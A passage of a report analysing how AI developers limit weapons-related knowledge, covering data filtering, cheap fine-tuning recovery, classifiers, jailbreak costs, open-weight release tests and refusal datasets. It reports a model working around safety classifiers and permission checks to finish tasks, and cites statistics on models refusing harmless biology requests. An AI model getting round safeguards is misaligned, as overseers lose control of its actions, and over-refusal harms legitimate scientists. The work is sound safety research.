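The filter's effect varied widely among viruses, which average losses do not show. In the largest model, retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 77% of the increase in loss among the virus families with enough test sequences. At 650 million parameters, the loss rose by 0.361 for human-infecting viruses outside the official lists of dangerous pathogens, but by only 0.070 for listed pathogens other than influenza A. Much of the filter's effect was therefore on viruses that worry biosecurity specialists less. The researchers link this pattern to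 how well the unfiltered model predicted each family, since performance can fall further where it was better to begin with.

Broader filters increased loss more, but with diminishing returns. At 650 million parameters, removing 42 times as many proteins increased loss by 0.161 instead of 0.102. For a developer worried about human viruses, deleting about one protein in 900 achieved most of the available effect.

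### Recovery for less than eighty dollars

The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had removed. Performance returned almost completely at every size. The most expensive case was filling in hidden amino acids with the 3-billion-parameter model, which took at most 24 × 10¹⁸ calculations. They assumed that an H100, a data-centre chip, works at 34% of its maximum speed of 989 × 10¹² calculations per second and costs $4 an hour:

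24 × 10¹⁸ / (0.34 × 989 × 10¹² × 3,600) ≈ 20 hours, or about $79

Because the researchers tested the models only at intervals, each recovery cost is a range. For the three larger sizes, starting from the broadest filter, the figures work out as follows:

| Parameters | Cost | Fine-tuning tokens | Share of pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | $1–1.50 | 0.26–0.39 billion | 0.08–0.12% |
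| 650 million | $14–15 | 0.92–1.05 billion | 0.29–0.33% |
| 3 billion | $47–79 | 0.79–1.31 billion | 0.25–0.42% |

The researchers conclude that larger models need a larger share of their pretraining tokens to recover, whereas Rathi and Radford found that the share shrinks as models grow. The two results may conflict less than they appear to, because Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining text, so the share could shrink even if the number of tokens needed for recovery rose. In the protein study, every model had the same amount of pretraining, so any increase in the tokens needed for recovery also increased the share.

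The upward trend is also uncertain between the two largest models. Their ranges overlap, so the higher price at 3 billion parameters may come entirely from the extra compute needed to process each token. Each model had only one training run, which makes small differences between sizes harder to trust.

The largest filtered model regained some of its missing ability from permitted data. Fine-tuning it on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins closed 63% of its original gap on viral mutations, though an unfiltered model given the same training still did considerably better.

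None of these tests measures the ability to cause harm, and the researchers know of no benchmark that converts such scores into biological risk. The estimates also leave out the cost of finding the data, which is reasonable here because most viral sequences are already public.

### Controlling pathogen data

If training on the missing data takes little compute, a government could try to restrict access to it. The protein study partly supports this idea, because filtering mostly affected the virus families removed from training, and models didn't easily make up the loss from other families. More than 100 researchers endorsed data controls at a 2025 conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering.

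Bloomfield and colleagues propose five Biosecurity Data Levels. Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. Level 1 covers data that would teach a model the general patterns of viruses that infect eukaryotes, and would require managed access with logs and limits on bulk downloads. Higher levels cover data from which a model could learn more dangerous things, up to data on variants more dangerous than those found in nature. Users would need accredited identities at level 2, approval for each use at level 3 and screening in advance at level 4.

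For the top two levels, researchers would work in a trusted research environment, a secure system where they run their code without removing the data. Staff would check results before release, and models trained on the most hazardous data could not have their parameters exported. England's OpenSAFELY handles health records in a similar way, though such systems have not supported very large training runs.

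Bloomfield and colleagues want an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules, because existing oversight in the United States often binds only scientists with government grants and leaves local committees to apply vague standards. Decisions would have deadlines and a right of appeal. The rules would lift restrictions on pathogens causing a major outbreak, when fast sharing saves lives.

The proposal covers only newly created data, which limits its effect on existing models. It would not have prevented the $79 recovery, because the sequences were already public. It also assumes that dangerous abilities depend especially on laboratory measurements of what viruses do. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and that the levels would need revision if such predictions are accurate enough.

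### Few tests on chemistry

No comparable experiments exist for chemistry. Li and colleagues chose not to apply unlearning to it, and Anthropic filtered chemistry data but reported only a single score for all of WMDP. Most of the available numbers measure what ordinary models know.

The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives biology and chemistry scores side by side for four open models:

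| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4% | 76.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2% | 65.9% |
| Code World Model | 78.1% | 64.6% |

All four models scored 10 to 17 points lower in chemistry than in biology. The chemistry questions may be harder, and the biology questions are unusually easy to guess, so the gap doesn't show that the models are less dangerous in chemistry. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model assessed on the same 408 chemistry questions, treats the score as a measure of knowledge only.

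The chemistry scores have a margin of error of more than four points either way because there are so few questions. A 2.9-point drop in accuracy, which Anthropic's filter caused on the whole benchmark, would be hard to detect on the chemistry questions alone.

A search of training data suggests why a chemistry filter would be difficult to build. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) counted chemical names in text used to train language models. Common substances such as glycerine appeared extremely often, and the researchers expected most of the mentions to be unrelated to weapons. A blocklist of such names would delete a lot of text about industrial and household chemistry. Rarer names clearly linked to chemical weapons are better signals, but they often appeared in languages other than English, so an English blocklist would miss some of the most relevant text.

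Industrial practice adds to the difficulty because a factory engineer may need to know how to buy, purify, store and dispose of a hazardous chemical, and much of that knowledge is useful for safety. The purpose is often evident from the combination of steps rather than from any one document. Refusals may have an advantage here because a hosted model can consider the whole conversation. However, no chemistry benchmark with RefusalBench's matched design has tested whether models do this well.

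### Nuclear secrecy and the classifier

Governments classify much of the most sensitive nuclear knowledge. Scientific American describes a US Department of Energy archive that includes results from classified experiments and weapons tests alongside unclassified research. Ordinary web data shouldn't contain the classified material, which leaves less for a filter to remove. It still contains open physics and engineering, along with whatever has leaked or been worked out independently.

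Unusually, a developer filtering that remainder may not be allowed to know what to look for. To address this for its hosted models, Anthropic built a classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for the US nuclear stockpile. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), the agency's experts began probing a Claude model in a top-secret environment in April 2024.

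According to Anthropic, the NNSA then wrote a list of signs that separate worrying conversations about weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff see it. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, generated hundreds of test prompts from the agency's examples, and sent back the results. The agency checked the labels, and the two sides repeated the process. Because the prompts were invented, they could test the classifier without Anthropic revealing users' conversations or the NNSA revealing secrets.

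In August 2025, Anthropic announced that the classifier had caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts in the test and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that the classifier was already running on a limited share of Claude's traffic.

Those three figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful, a far higher share than in real traffic. If the test contained 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and zero false alarms on 80 prompts is compatible with an underlying false-alarm rate of almost 4%. The classifier did produce false alarms in real use. During a period of tension in the Middle East, it flagged conversations about the news. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier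 also caught Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running.

This safeguard applies to conversations and leaves the model's knowledge unchanged. Using a similar list to filter pretraining data would be harder. The developer would have to apply it to hundreds of millions of documents, and to check the results fully, the NNSA would have to compare them with information that most of the developer's staff aren't allowed to see. A very precise list would also reveal which public statements are correct. GRAM's nuclear module avoided the problem by using a public collection of nuclear physics papers, so it couldn't test the removal of weapons secrets.

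Under the "born secret" doctrine in US law, nuclear weapons design information is restricted even when someone derives it without seeing any classified source. *AI “Born Secret”?*, an article from Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP), describes a 1979 case in which the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about nuclear weapons. The government conceded that the science was public but argued that the danger lay in bringing certain concepts together for the first time. The court granted a preliminary injunction.

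A filter that judges one document at a time can't detect a secret that a reader could learn only by combining several harmless documents. A model might combine the same information in its answer, and a developer without the relevant clearance might not recognise that the answer is correct.

Secrecy may also offer less protection in future. The Decoder reports that the Pentagon has been planning secure environments in which AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. Previously, models had only been allowed to read such data. The reported examples are surveillance reports and battlefield assessments, not weapon designs. But any secret used in training could become part of the model's parameters, and anyone who obtained those parameters might be able to extract it.

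## Hosted models and open-weight releases

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can leave weapons-related knowledge in the parameters and control who can use it. Once the developer publishes the parameters, those controls no longer apply, and protection depends on what knowledge the parameters contain and how robust the model's refusals are.

### Sending dangerous requests to a weaker model

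Anthropic's most capable public models rely heavily on safeguards outside the model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical parameters. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of those blocks, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the versions released in November.

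The shared model has extensive knowledge of virology. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a test of virology questions with images, where experts averaged 0.221. Biology experts who probed it on weapons scenarios gave it a median of 2 out of 4 for usefulness, which means it would save an expert meaningful time. Anthropic judged that the model crosses the lower of the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons but not the higher one. Several of the scores come from an earlier snapshot without refusals, because refusals had lowered the results.

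Fable's main protection is a set of safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that look for restricted biology tasks in requests and for harmful content in answers. In Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company explains that when a classifier fires, the system passes the request to Opus 5, a model with less biological ability. In the earlier notation, the expected harm of a malicious request is then

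expected harm = *m* × *c*₁ × *h*₁ + (1 − *m*) × *c*₂ × *h*₂

Here *m* is the chance that the classifier misses the request, and the subscripts 1 and 2 refer to the strong and weaker models. Rerouting lowers *h* for a single request without removing anything from the strong model. Suppose that the classifier misses 1% of malicious requests, that both models are equally likely to comply, and that the weaker model's help is a tenth as harmful. Rerouting then cuts expected harm by 89%, and about nine-tenths of the remaining harm comes from the weaker model. Beyond a certain point, improving the classifier therefore matters less than the safety of the weaker model.

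### Moving the boundary

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. It expected this to frustrate biologists, but refining the classifiers first would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. In August 2026 it announced an update that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. People asking about symptoms, lab results or school biology should now usually get an answer from Fable itself.

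To make the change, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define restricted content, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, generated new training examples from the rules, and retrained the classifier. The work took several weeks and, unlike a change to a pretraining filter, didn't require pretraining the model again.

The new boundary still covers some requests that are very probably harmless, as a safety margin. Fable also still hands off requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Anthropic concedes that the model isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The company gives live vaccines as an example of the difficulty, since making one requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Another example is captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed after isolating components of snake venom.

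The 85% figure measures the benefit to users. On safety, Anthropic reports only that the retrained classifier still generally fires on harmful and dual-use research content. A classifier can produce fewer fallbacks by distinguishing requests better or by firing less readily on all requests, and outsiders would need the rate of missed harmful requests to tell how much each contributed here.

### Letting some users through

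The same request can reach a classifier from a vaccine laboratory or from someone planning an attack, so developers also check who is asking. OpenAI's *Life science research special access program* offers less restricted answers to selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. Before granting access, OpenAI considers an institution's biosafety and security controls and its planned use of the model. The company acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for legitimate researchers.

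Anthropic is working with the US government to set up a similar programme for life scientists. According to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, the first participants have enrolled, but most biology and chemistry researchers can use only the weaker Opus models for now.

These programmes give different users different capabilities, as GRAM's removable modules would. But Fable always contains the full capability, so a user who jailbreaks the model can use it. However, Anthropic can give a newly approved laboratory access without changing how it trains the model.

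### Several layers and their common weaknesses

The classifiers work alongside refusal training. Anthropic lists several other protections against chemical and biological misuse, including controls on who is exempt from the classifiers, rewards for people who report flaws, and security against theft of the parameters. It believes the protections together make the risk of catastrophe low but not negligible. In 2025, OpenAI described another design for ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could carry out tasks on a computer. A fast classifier picked out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model then judged whether the content broke the rules.

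The layers share weaknesses, so their combined failure rate is higher than the product of their separate rates. If an input classifier missed 1% of harmful requests, the model complied with 1% of them, and an output classifier missed 1% of harmful answers, one request in a million would get through, provided the failures were independent. But a request that convincingly imitates vaccine research could get past the input classifier, lead the model to comply, and produce an answer that the output classifier also misses. To know how much protection each layer adds, one would need to know how often it stops requests that get past the others, and developers rarely publish that.

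The refusal layer can also weaken from one version to the next. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, though safety instructions supplied on Anthropic's own website improved its behaviour. Anthropic's internal monitoring also caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish a user's task. These cases and other such workarounds together made up less than 0.01% of monitored outputs. The cases did not involve weapons, but they show that a developer can't assume a model won't work around external safeguards.

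Outside tests suggest that the quality of safeguards varies widely between developers. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimated cost differed more than a hundredfold between models. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. A well-funded group could afford that, but the developer can watch for the attack and respond.

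The developer of a hosted model can also fix flaws after release. In *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), FAR.AI describes finding critical vulnerabilities in the safeguards of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, including those for CBRN risks, and working with both models' developers to reduce the risk. Monitoring also helps the developer learn who is trying to misuse the model, as in the attempts at weapons-related biology that the American broadcaster WDBO reported in September 2026.

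Hosted safeguards work only on the traffic that passes through them. In May 2025, Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argued that the company's new protections met its own standard for weapons risks. But The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from that month until April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on conversations with contractors. The number of chats doesn't indicate how many were harmful, and contractors are easier to identify than the public. Still, a gap like this can last for months and leaves only the model's own refusals in place, so an attacker wouldn't need a jailbreak to get past the classifiers. Knowledge the model had never learned would still have been unavailable in those conversations.

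### What developers disclose about filtering

Filtering could provide that extra protection for hosted models, but developers disclose little about whether they use it against weapons knowledge. For Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification", but doesn't specify whether any of them target weapons. Chen and colleagues trained models specifically for Anthropic's published experiment and did not state that the company would filter the data for its products. Jerry Wei's later explanation of why filtering was a poor fit suggests that the company gives it a minor role at most.

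OpenAI listed CBRN information among the material it filtered out of GPT-4o's training data in the model's 2024 system card. It did not publish its filtering rules, the share of text it removed, or a comparison with an unfiltered model. Google, in its model card for Gemini 3 Pro, lists safety filtering as one step in preparing training data but doesn't mention weapons.

A detailed account of a filter's rules could help people find the material it removes, which is a reason to keep some of this secret. The size of the filter's effect is much less sensitive. O'Brien and colleagues published their filter's effect on proxy scores, and a company could report the same comparison for a small version of its own model.

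### What remains after a download

An input or output classifier is a separate program that the developer runs alongside the model. A person who downloads the parameters can run the model without the classifier, so no requests or responses are checked. The only safeguards that come with the parameters are the model's refusals and any gaps in its knowledge.

Most people use large open-weight models through companies that host them, and those companies can add their own classifiers. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that classify content according to a written policy the host supplies. A classifier can protect a service with many ordinary users, but it doesn't constrain someone who rents servers and runs the model privately, or a host that chooses not to use one.

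The developer's main chance to act is therefore before it publishes the parameters. It can test the model as an attacker would, remove capabilities, delay the release, or keep the parameters private.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI used some of these options in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. It reused GPT-4o's CBRN filters on the pretraining data and trained the models to refuse. It assumed that attackers would remove the refusals, so its researchers removed them first and tested the resulting model.

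Wallace, Watkins and colleagues describe the test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to comply with harmful requests, then trained it further to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity. The biology version could browse the web. They compared both versions with o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" threshold for dangerous capability, and with open-weight models from other developers.

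The modified models did worse than o3 in both areas. Gpt-oss was slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models but did not substantially advance what was already available. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

The test is much more informative than a refusal rate because it estimates *h* after an attacker has brought *c* close to 1. Few attackers in 2025 had OpenAI's computing power or experience in training models. But OpenAI can't withdraw the parameters, so the test also had to account for later attackers with better methods and more capable AI assistants, which is much harder.

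Comparing a release with existing open-weight models has another weakness, because each release becomes part of the comparison for the next. If each new model is 5% more dangerous than the most dangerous one available, ten releases raise the danger by 63%. A fixed limit avoids this. OpenAI's threshold was a fixed limit, although it still allowed considerable capability below it.

Even with the filter, gpt-oss-120b had one of the two highest scores on WMDP's biology questions, which test proxy knowledge, in the comparison reported for Code World Model. Without an otherwise identical unfiltered model, we can't tell from the score how much the filter removed. But the score does show that a model with documented CBRN filtering can retain substantial knowledge of neighbouring biology. A developer would want a narrow filter to preserve that knowledge, though an attacker would also need it to work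 out what the filter removed.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the removal of hacking data

In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI publicised the effect of data filtering on Kimi K3.1 Pro, a much stronger open-weight model than those in *Deep Ignorance*. Moonshot had removed data about cyberattacks, not biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Kimi K3.1 Pro belongs to a family of models with about 3 trillion parameters, more than 400 times as many as the *Deep Ignorance* models. Moonshot first offered it through its own service and planned to publish the parameters by 4 November.

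Tests of the previous model, Kimi K3, had shown why refusals alone were a poor safeguard. British and American government testers found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. Its limited ability did more to contain the risk than its refusals did. In results published by NIST, the US standards agency, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models.

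For K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the training text and the reinforcement-learning environments, simulated tasks where a model practises and receives rewards. The company tried to keep the model's general coding skill. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) quotes the company as aiming not to release parameters that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

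Moonshot measured the effect on an internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the company's scores alongside those of two other open-weight models:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, with cyber data removed | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

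The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19.0%. It also made the model score below DeepSeek's instead of above it, which matters if the aim is to avoid making the most capable open-weight hacking model. But K3.1 Pro still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3. The additional training raised the score by 47.7 points with the removal and would have raised it by 57.2 points without it, so filtering prevented only about a sixth of the increase. O'Brien's description of Moonshot's results as weak seems fair.

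The timing of the filter may be one reason. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of K3. Unless Moonshot had already filtered K3's pretraining text, the new model started with whatever K3 had learned about hacking. Rathi and Radford's medical filter was much less effective when they started it partway through pretraining, and post-training starts even later.

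Another likely reason is that hacking overlaps heavily with ordinary programming. A model that can analyze a large program and find its bugs already has many of the skills needed to exploit them, and Moonshot deliberately kept those skills. Weapons science may depend more on precise experimental results, so the Kimi result doesn't predict what a biology filter would do at this scale. The result does lend some support to the worry that strong models can make up for missing specialist data with general ability.

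Moonshot announced no comparable removal of weapons data, so a downloaded copy relies mostly on refusals to avoid helping with biological and chemical weapons. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026), a test for FAR.AI, found that the model answered only 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but that attackers could bypass its refusals. Kimi K2.6, an earlier model in the family, often refused ordinary protein design, which suggests that such refusals may hinder legitimate users more than attackers.

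### Official guidance

Developers can voluntarily sign the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models and requires signatories to assess CBRN risks. As examples of safeguards, it lists filtering training data, monitoring inputs and outputs, training a model to refuse, and limiting access to vetted users, but it doesn't require any particular one.

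The code requires safeguards to be robust enough against attacks, including jailbreaks and fine-tuning, for the way the developer releases the model. A company that hosts its model can meet part of this requirement by controlling who may fine-tune it. For an open-weight model, refusal training alone would be hard to defend under that standard. Filtering the training data would be easier to defend, except against an attacker who combines fine-tuning with a relevant passage supplied in the prompt. The AI Act exempts many open-source models from some of its duties, but not models that pose systemic risks.

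Chinese guidance addresses training data more directly. The *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024), from a national standards committee, calls on developers to exclude sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but sets no test of how completely they should do so. A developer could therefore follow it in good faith and still release a model with substantial weapons-related knowledge.

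## Whether weapons categories belong in refusal datasets

A developer that follows such guidance and keeps weapons data out of training still has to decide what to do about its own refusal demonstrations. A dialogue in which someone asks for help with a biological weapon and the model declines may teach the model to refuse, but it may also contain some of the information the developer wanted to keep out.

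### What existing datasets contain

Most public collections of harmful prompts contain no replies, and researchers use them to test how often a model refuses. A builder can easily turn one into training data by attaching a refusal to each prompt. *PsychoSafe* (2026) does this with prompts from 16 public benchmarks. It groups conventional weapons with chemical and biological ones, so questions about rifles and pathogens share a refusal strategy.

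General-purpose collections cover these weapons unevenly. HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has more items on copyright than on chemical and biological harm, according to the counts in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026). *Palette* (2026) merges prompts from HarmBench and four other benchmarks into a set of 1,186 with five categories, none of them for weapons. AdvBench, another common source, came without category labels. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) used a language model to label it, while *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) used keywords and spot checks, so the number of weapons prompts in AdvBench depends partly on the labeling method.

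RefuseWeb's instructions don't mention weapons, and the omission may come from an earlier list. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) uses eleven harm categories. Eight match the RefuseWeb list in the same order, and one of the other three is CBRN. The two lists probably share a source, in which case Maini and colleagues may never have considered whether to include weapons.

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), an industry benchmark, gives chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and high-yield explosive weapons the same weight as each of its 11 other hazards. FORTRESS pairs each adversarial prompt with a harmless one, and *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (2025) adds a generated set to its weapons prompts. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) covers only biology, but in much more depth.

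| Dataset | Prompts about these weapons | Harmless counterparts | Nuclear category |
|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate, both sets | 2,000 | None | Yes |
| BioTIER | 398 | 144 | No |
| Generated set in *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* | 200 | None | Yes |
| FORTRESS, including explosives | 180 | 180 | Yes |
| HarmBench | 56 | None | No |
| SomaliBench, in two languages | 15 | None | Yes |

The prompts also differ in who wrote them. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote BioTIER's by hand, and each prompt had to pass three rounds of expert review. AILuminate's prompts came from three paid suppliers, which could use language models to write them as long as they recorded doing so. Fifteen volunteers then checked 30 to 50 prompts each for realism. That covers at most 750 prompts, and the English sets alone contain 24,000.

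These choices determine how detailed the prompts are. Half of AILuminate's prompts imitate a user who asks outright for something harmful, and half imitate one who knows a little about AI safety and might claim to be a researcher. Neither is an expert. BioTIER's prompts range from a single sentence to several paragraphs of background, and some require specialist knowledge to understand. Of the prompts a model should refuse, 249 cover the narrow set of topics that Marshall and colleagues consider most dangerous, and 149 cover research with both medical uses and notable potential for misuse. Unlike WMDP's questions, BioTIER's prompts therefore cover the dangerous subjects themselves, but BioTIER measures only whether a model gives a substantive answer, not whether the answer is right.

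Builders have to invent such prompts partly because real ones are scarce. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) draws 200 harmful prompts from a benchmark and from a large collection of real conversations. All ten prompts on indiscriminate weapons come from the benchmark, and none come from the 60 real prompts chosen to reflect natural use. Invented prompts may differ from what a malicious user would type, but a sample this small can't show how.

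Published training recipes reveal less than the tests do. For its open model Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA put unsafe prompts inside wrappers designed to produce safe replies, then filtered the replies with a classifier (*Nemotron 3 Nano*, 2025). In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI classed 67% of its safety-related prompts as "illicit", a category that combines general wrongdoing, cybercrime, and biological and chemical weapons. The figure is therefore only a loose upper limit on the share about weapons.

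### How builders withhold hazardous material

Weidener and colleagues published all 141 ordinary prompts in RefusalBench but withheld the 15 that a model should always refuse, along with the models' full responses. They replaced each withheld prompt with its hash, a digital fingerprint computed from the text. To write these prompts, they chose 15 of 43 eligible records of high-risk proteins and organisms and inserted each into one of eight generic templates, which contain no biological detail themselves.

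A hash hides a text only if outsiders can't guess the text. The public files identify the database record behind each prompt, so anyone who also had the templates could rebuild the prompts and check them against the hashes. That would do little harm here because the templates are so general. Hashing would better protect a detailed, expert-written prompt, since nobody could reconstruct it from a template.

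Other dataset builders restrict access. SecureBio, the organisation behind BioTIER, shares its data on request with groups that have a record in AI safety research, and it withholds some prompts to detect models trained on the rest. Marshall and colleagues also replaced the name of one theme with a code, because nearly every model they tested answered questions about it. MLCommons, which runs AILuminate, publishes a tenth of its practice set. That tenth would include about 100 weapons prompts if the sample is proportional. MLCommons supplies the full practice set on request and keeps the official test set secret, mainly so that developers can't train on it.

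Withholding material achieves less when it is available elsewhere. The SomaliBench researchers don't print harmful prompts in their paper, but they took the English versions from HarmBench and AdvBench. Researchers must register to download WMDP's biology forget set, but its papers come from PubMed, a public index of biomedical research. O'Brien and colleagues held back the documents that their filter removed, though most came from an openly available web dataset. The last two restrictions protect the selection of documents more than their text. They still have some value, because an attacker without the selection has to sort relevant documents from irrelevant ones.

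Secrecy also makes the data harder to check. An outside biologist can't judge whether the theme that Marshall and colleagues anonymised deserves a refusal, and a developer that wants to fix the gap has to apply for access first.

### What inclusion could cost

A request can leak information even when the reply is a refusal. If the request mentions that a certain technique works on a certain organism, a model pretrained on the dialogue learns to predict that statement too. Post-training usually avoids this, but anyone who obtains a few hundred prompts written by specialists still learns which topics the specialists fear most and which obstacles they expect an attacker to face.

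A refusal can also reveal dangerous information. RefuseWeb's dialogues explain why a request is harmful, which is sensible for harassment or fraud, but for a weapon, a precise explanation could confirm that the proposed method would work. A safer explanation would mention the possible harm and leave out the mechanism.

These risks come almost entirely from detail. A reader learns nothing dangerous from a request to "help me make a biological weapon" or from a reply that declines because such weapons could kill many people.

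False assurance is harder to avoid. If a model refuses all *n* prompts in a test, the highest failure rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For SomaliBench's 15 weapons prompts this is 18%, for HarmBench's 56 about 5%, and for the 1,000 in one AILuminate set 0.3%. Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 100,000 would take nearly 300,000 prompts. The formula also assumes that the prompts are a random sample of the requests a model will receive, but an attacker looks for requests the builder didn't think of.

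BioTIER's results show such a gap. Its four best models refused between 94% and 96% of the prompts they should have refused, but the anonymised theme accounted for 42% to 45% of their failures. These models answered up to 83% of the prompts in that theme, and most of the 52 models answered all of them. A refusal dataset that left out this theme would probably produce the same pattern, and the average score would barely reflect it.

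Average refusal rates can also change within weeks. Marshall and colleagues retested four hosted models in July 2026, weeks after the first test. GPT-5.5's refusal rate had fallen from 67% to 52% and Grok 4.20's from 80% to 68%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%. Claude Opus 4.8's hadn't changed.

Refusals in one model also do little if another model answers. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 prompts. Adding five other permissive models raised the total only to 388, so an attacker who just wants a reply hardly needs to try more than one model. Since BioTIER doesn't measure correctness, the number of useful answers is unknown and probably smaller.

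The third drawback affects scientists, because models also refuse questions in neighbouring subjects. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, ordinary refusal training on WMDP-style questions lowered the average score in biology, virology and non-technical subjects by 14 to 34 points in all five models tested. With Token Inoculation, which also trains the model on marked hazardous answers, the change ranged from a 16-point fall to a 1-point rise.

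Training on too few helpful examples can make a model refuse harmless requests. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) trained five models on refusals alone. Three refused more than 80% of harmless requests within 10 training steps, and the other two did so within 30. Adding helpful examples restored some selectivity, but the best ratio varied. When 95% of the training examples were helpful, one model still refused 92.4% of harmful requests, but another refused only 79%.

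More helpful examples aren't always enough. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, ordinary refusal training badly damaged science scores even though refusals made up only about 7% of the examples. The choice of harmless requests may matter more than their number. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) found that adding harmless prompts with dangerous-sounding wording further reduced over-refusal, even in a mixture that already included harmless prompts close to the refusal boundary. That experiment dealt with political persuasion, so it supports the method but doesn't show how well it would work in virology.

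BioTIER suggests that refusal datasets need harmless examples close to the boundary with dangerous questions. Ten of the 24 themes in its harmless set are of this kind, including general questions about virology, biosafety and the history of bioweapons. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the highest refusal rate on dangerous prompts, answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones, and its refusals of harmless prompts were concentrated in these ten themes. Most of the 52 models answered over 98% of the harmless prompts, but many of those models also answered the dangerous ones.

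Refusing more dangerous prompts doesn't have to make a model less willing to answer harmless ones. When Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous prompts rose, its answers to harmless prompts changed by no more than about two points. But nearly all of its refusals in July came from Google's interface to the model, whereas almost none of its earlier ones did. The improvement is therefore better evidence for putting a separate filter around a hosted model than for adding refusal demonstrations.

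### What omission would leave open

Weapons categories belong in refusal datasets because capability removal is incomplete, even where a developer has tried it. OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for gpt-oss-120b. In BioTIER, that model had the highest refusal rate of any open-weight model, at 47.1%, but it still gave a substantive answer to more than half of the prompts it should have refused. Some of those answers may have been wrong, but a developer can't count on a filter to make every answer useless.

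Training a model to refuse other harmful requests may not teach it to refuse requests about biological weapons. Only 10 of BioTIER's 398 prompts drew a refusal from every model in at least seven of ten attempts. Nearly all the models had presumably been trained to refuse some harmful requests, so refusal training doesn't seem to carry over reliably to dangerous biology. Developers keep most of their training data secret, however, so there is no way to tell how many of the models were trained on biological refusals.

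A model trained on perfectly filtered data could still use sensitive information supplied in a prompt, so preventing this requires refusals or an outside safeguard. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the same ability could be useful in a hosted service, where a developer could keep sensitive knowledge in a separate database and let the model read it only when a trusted user asks. That service would need refusals too, because other users could still paste in their own documents.

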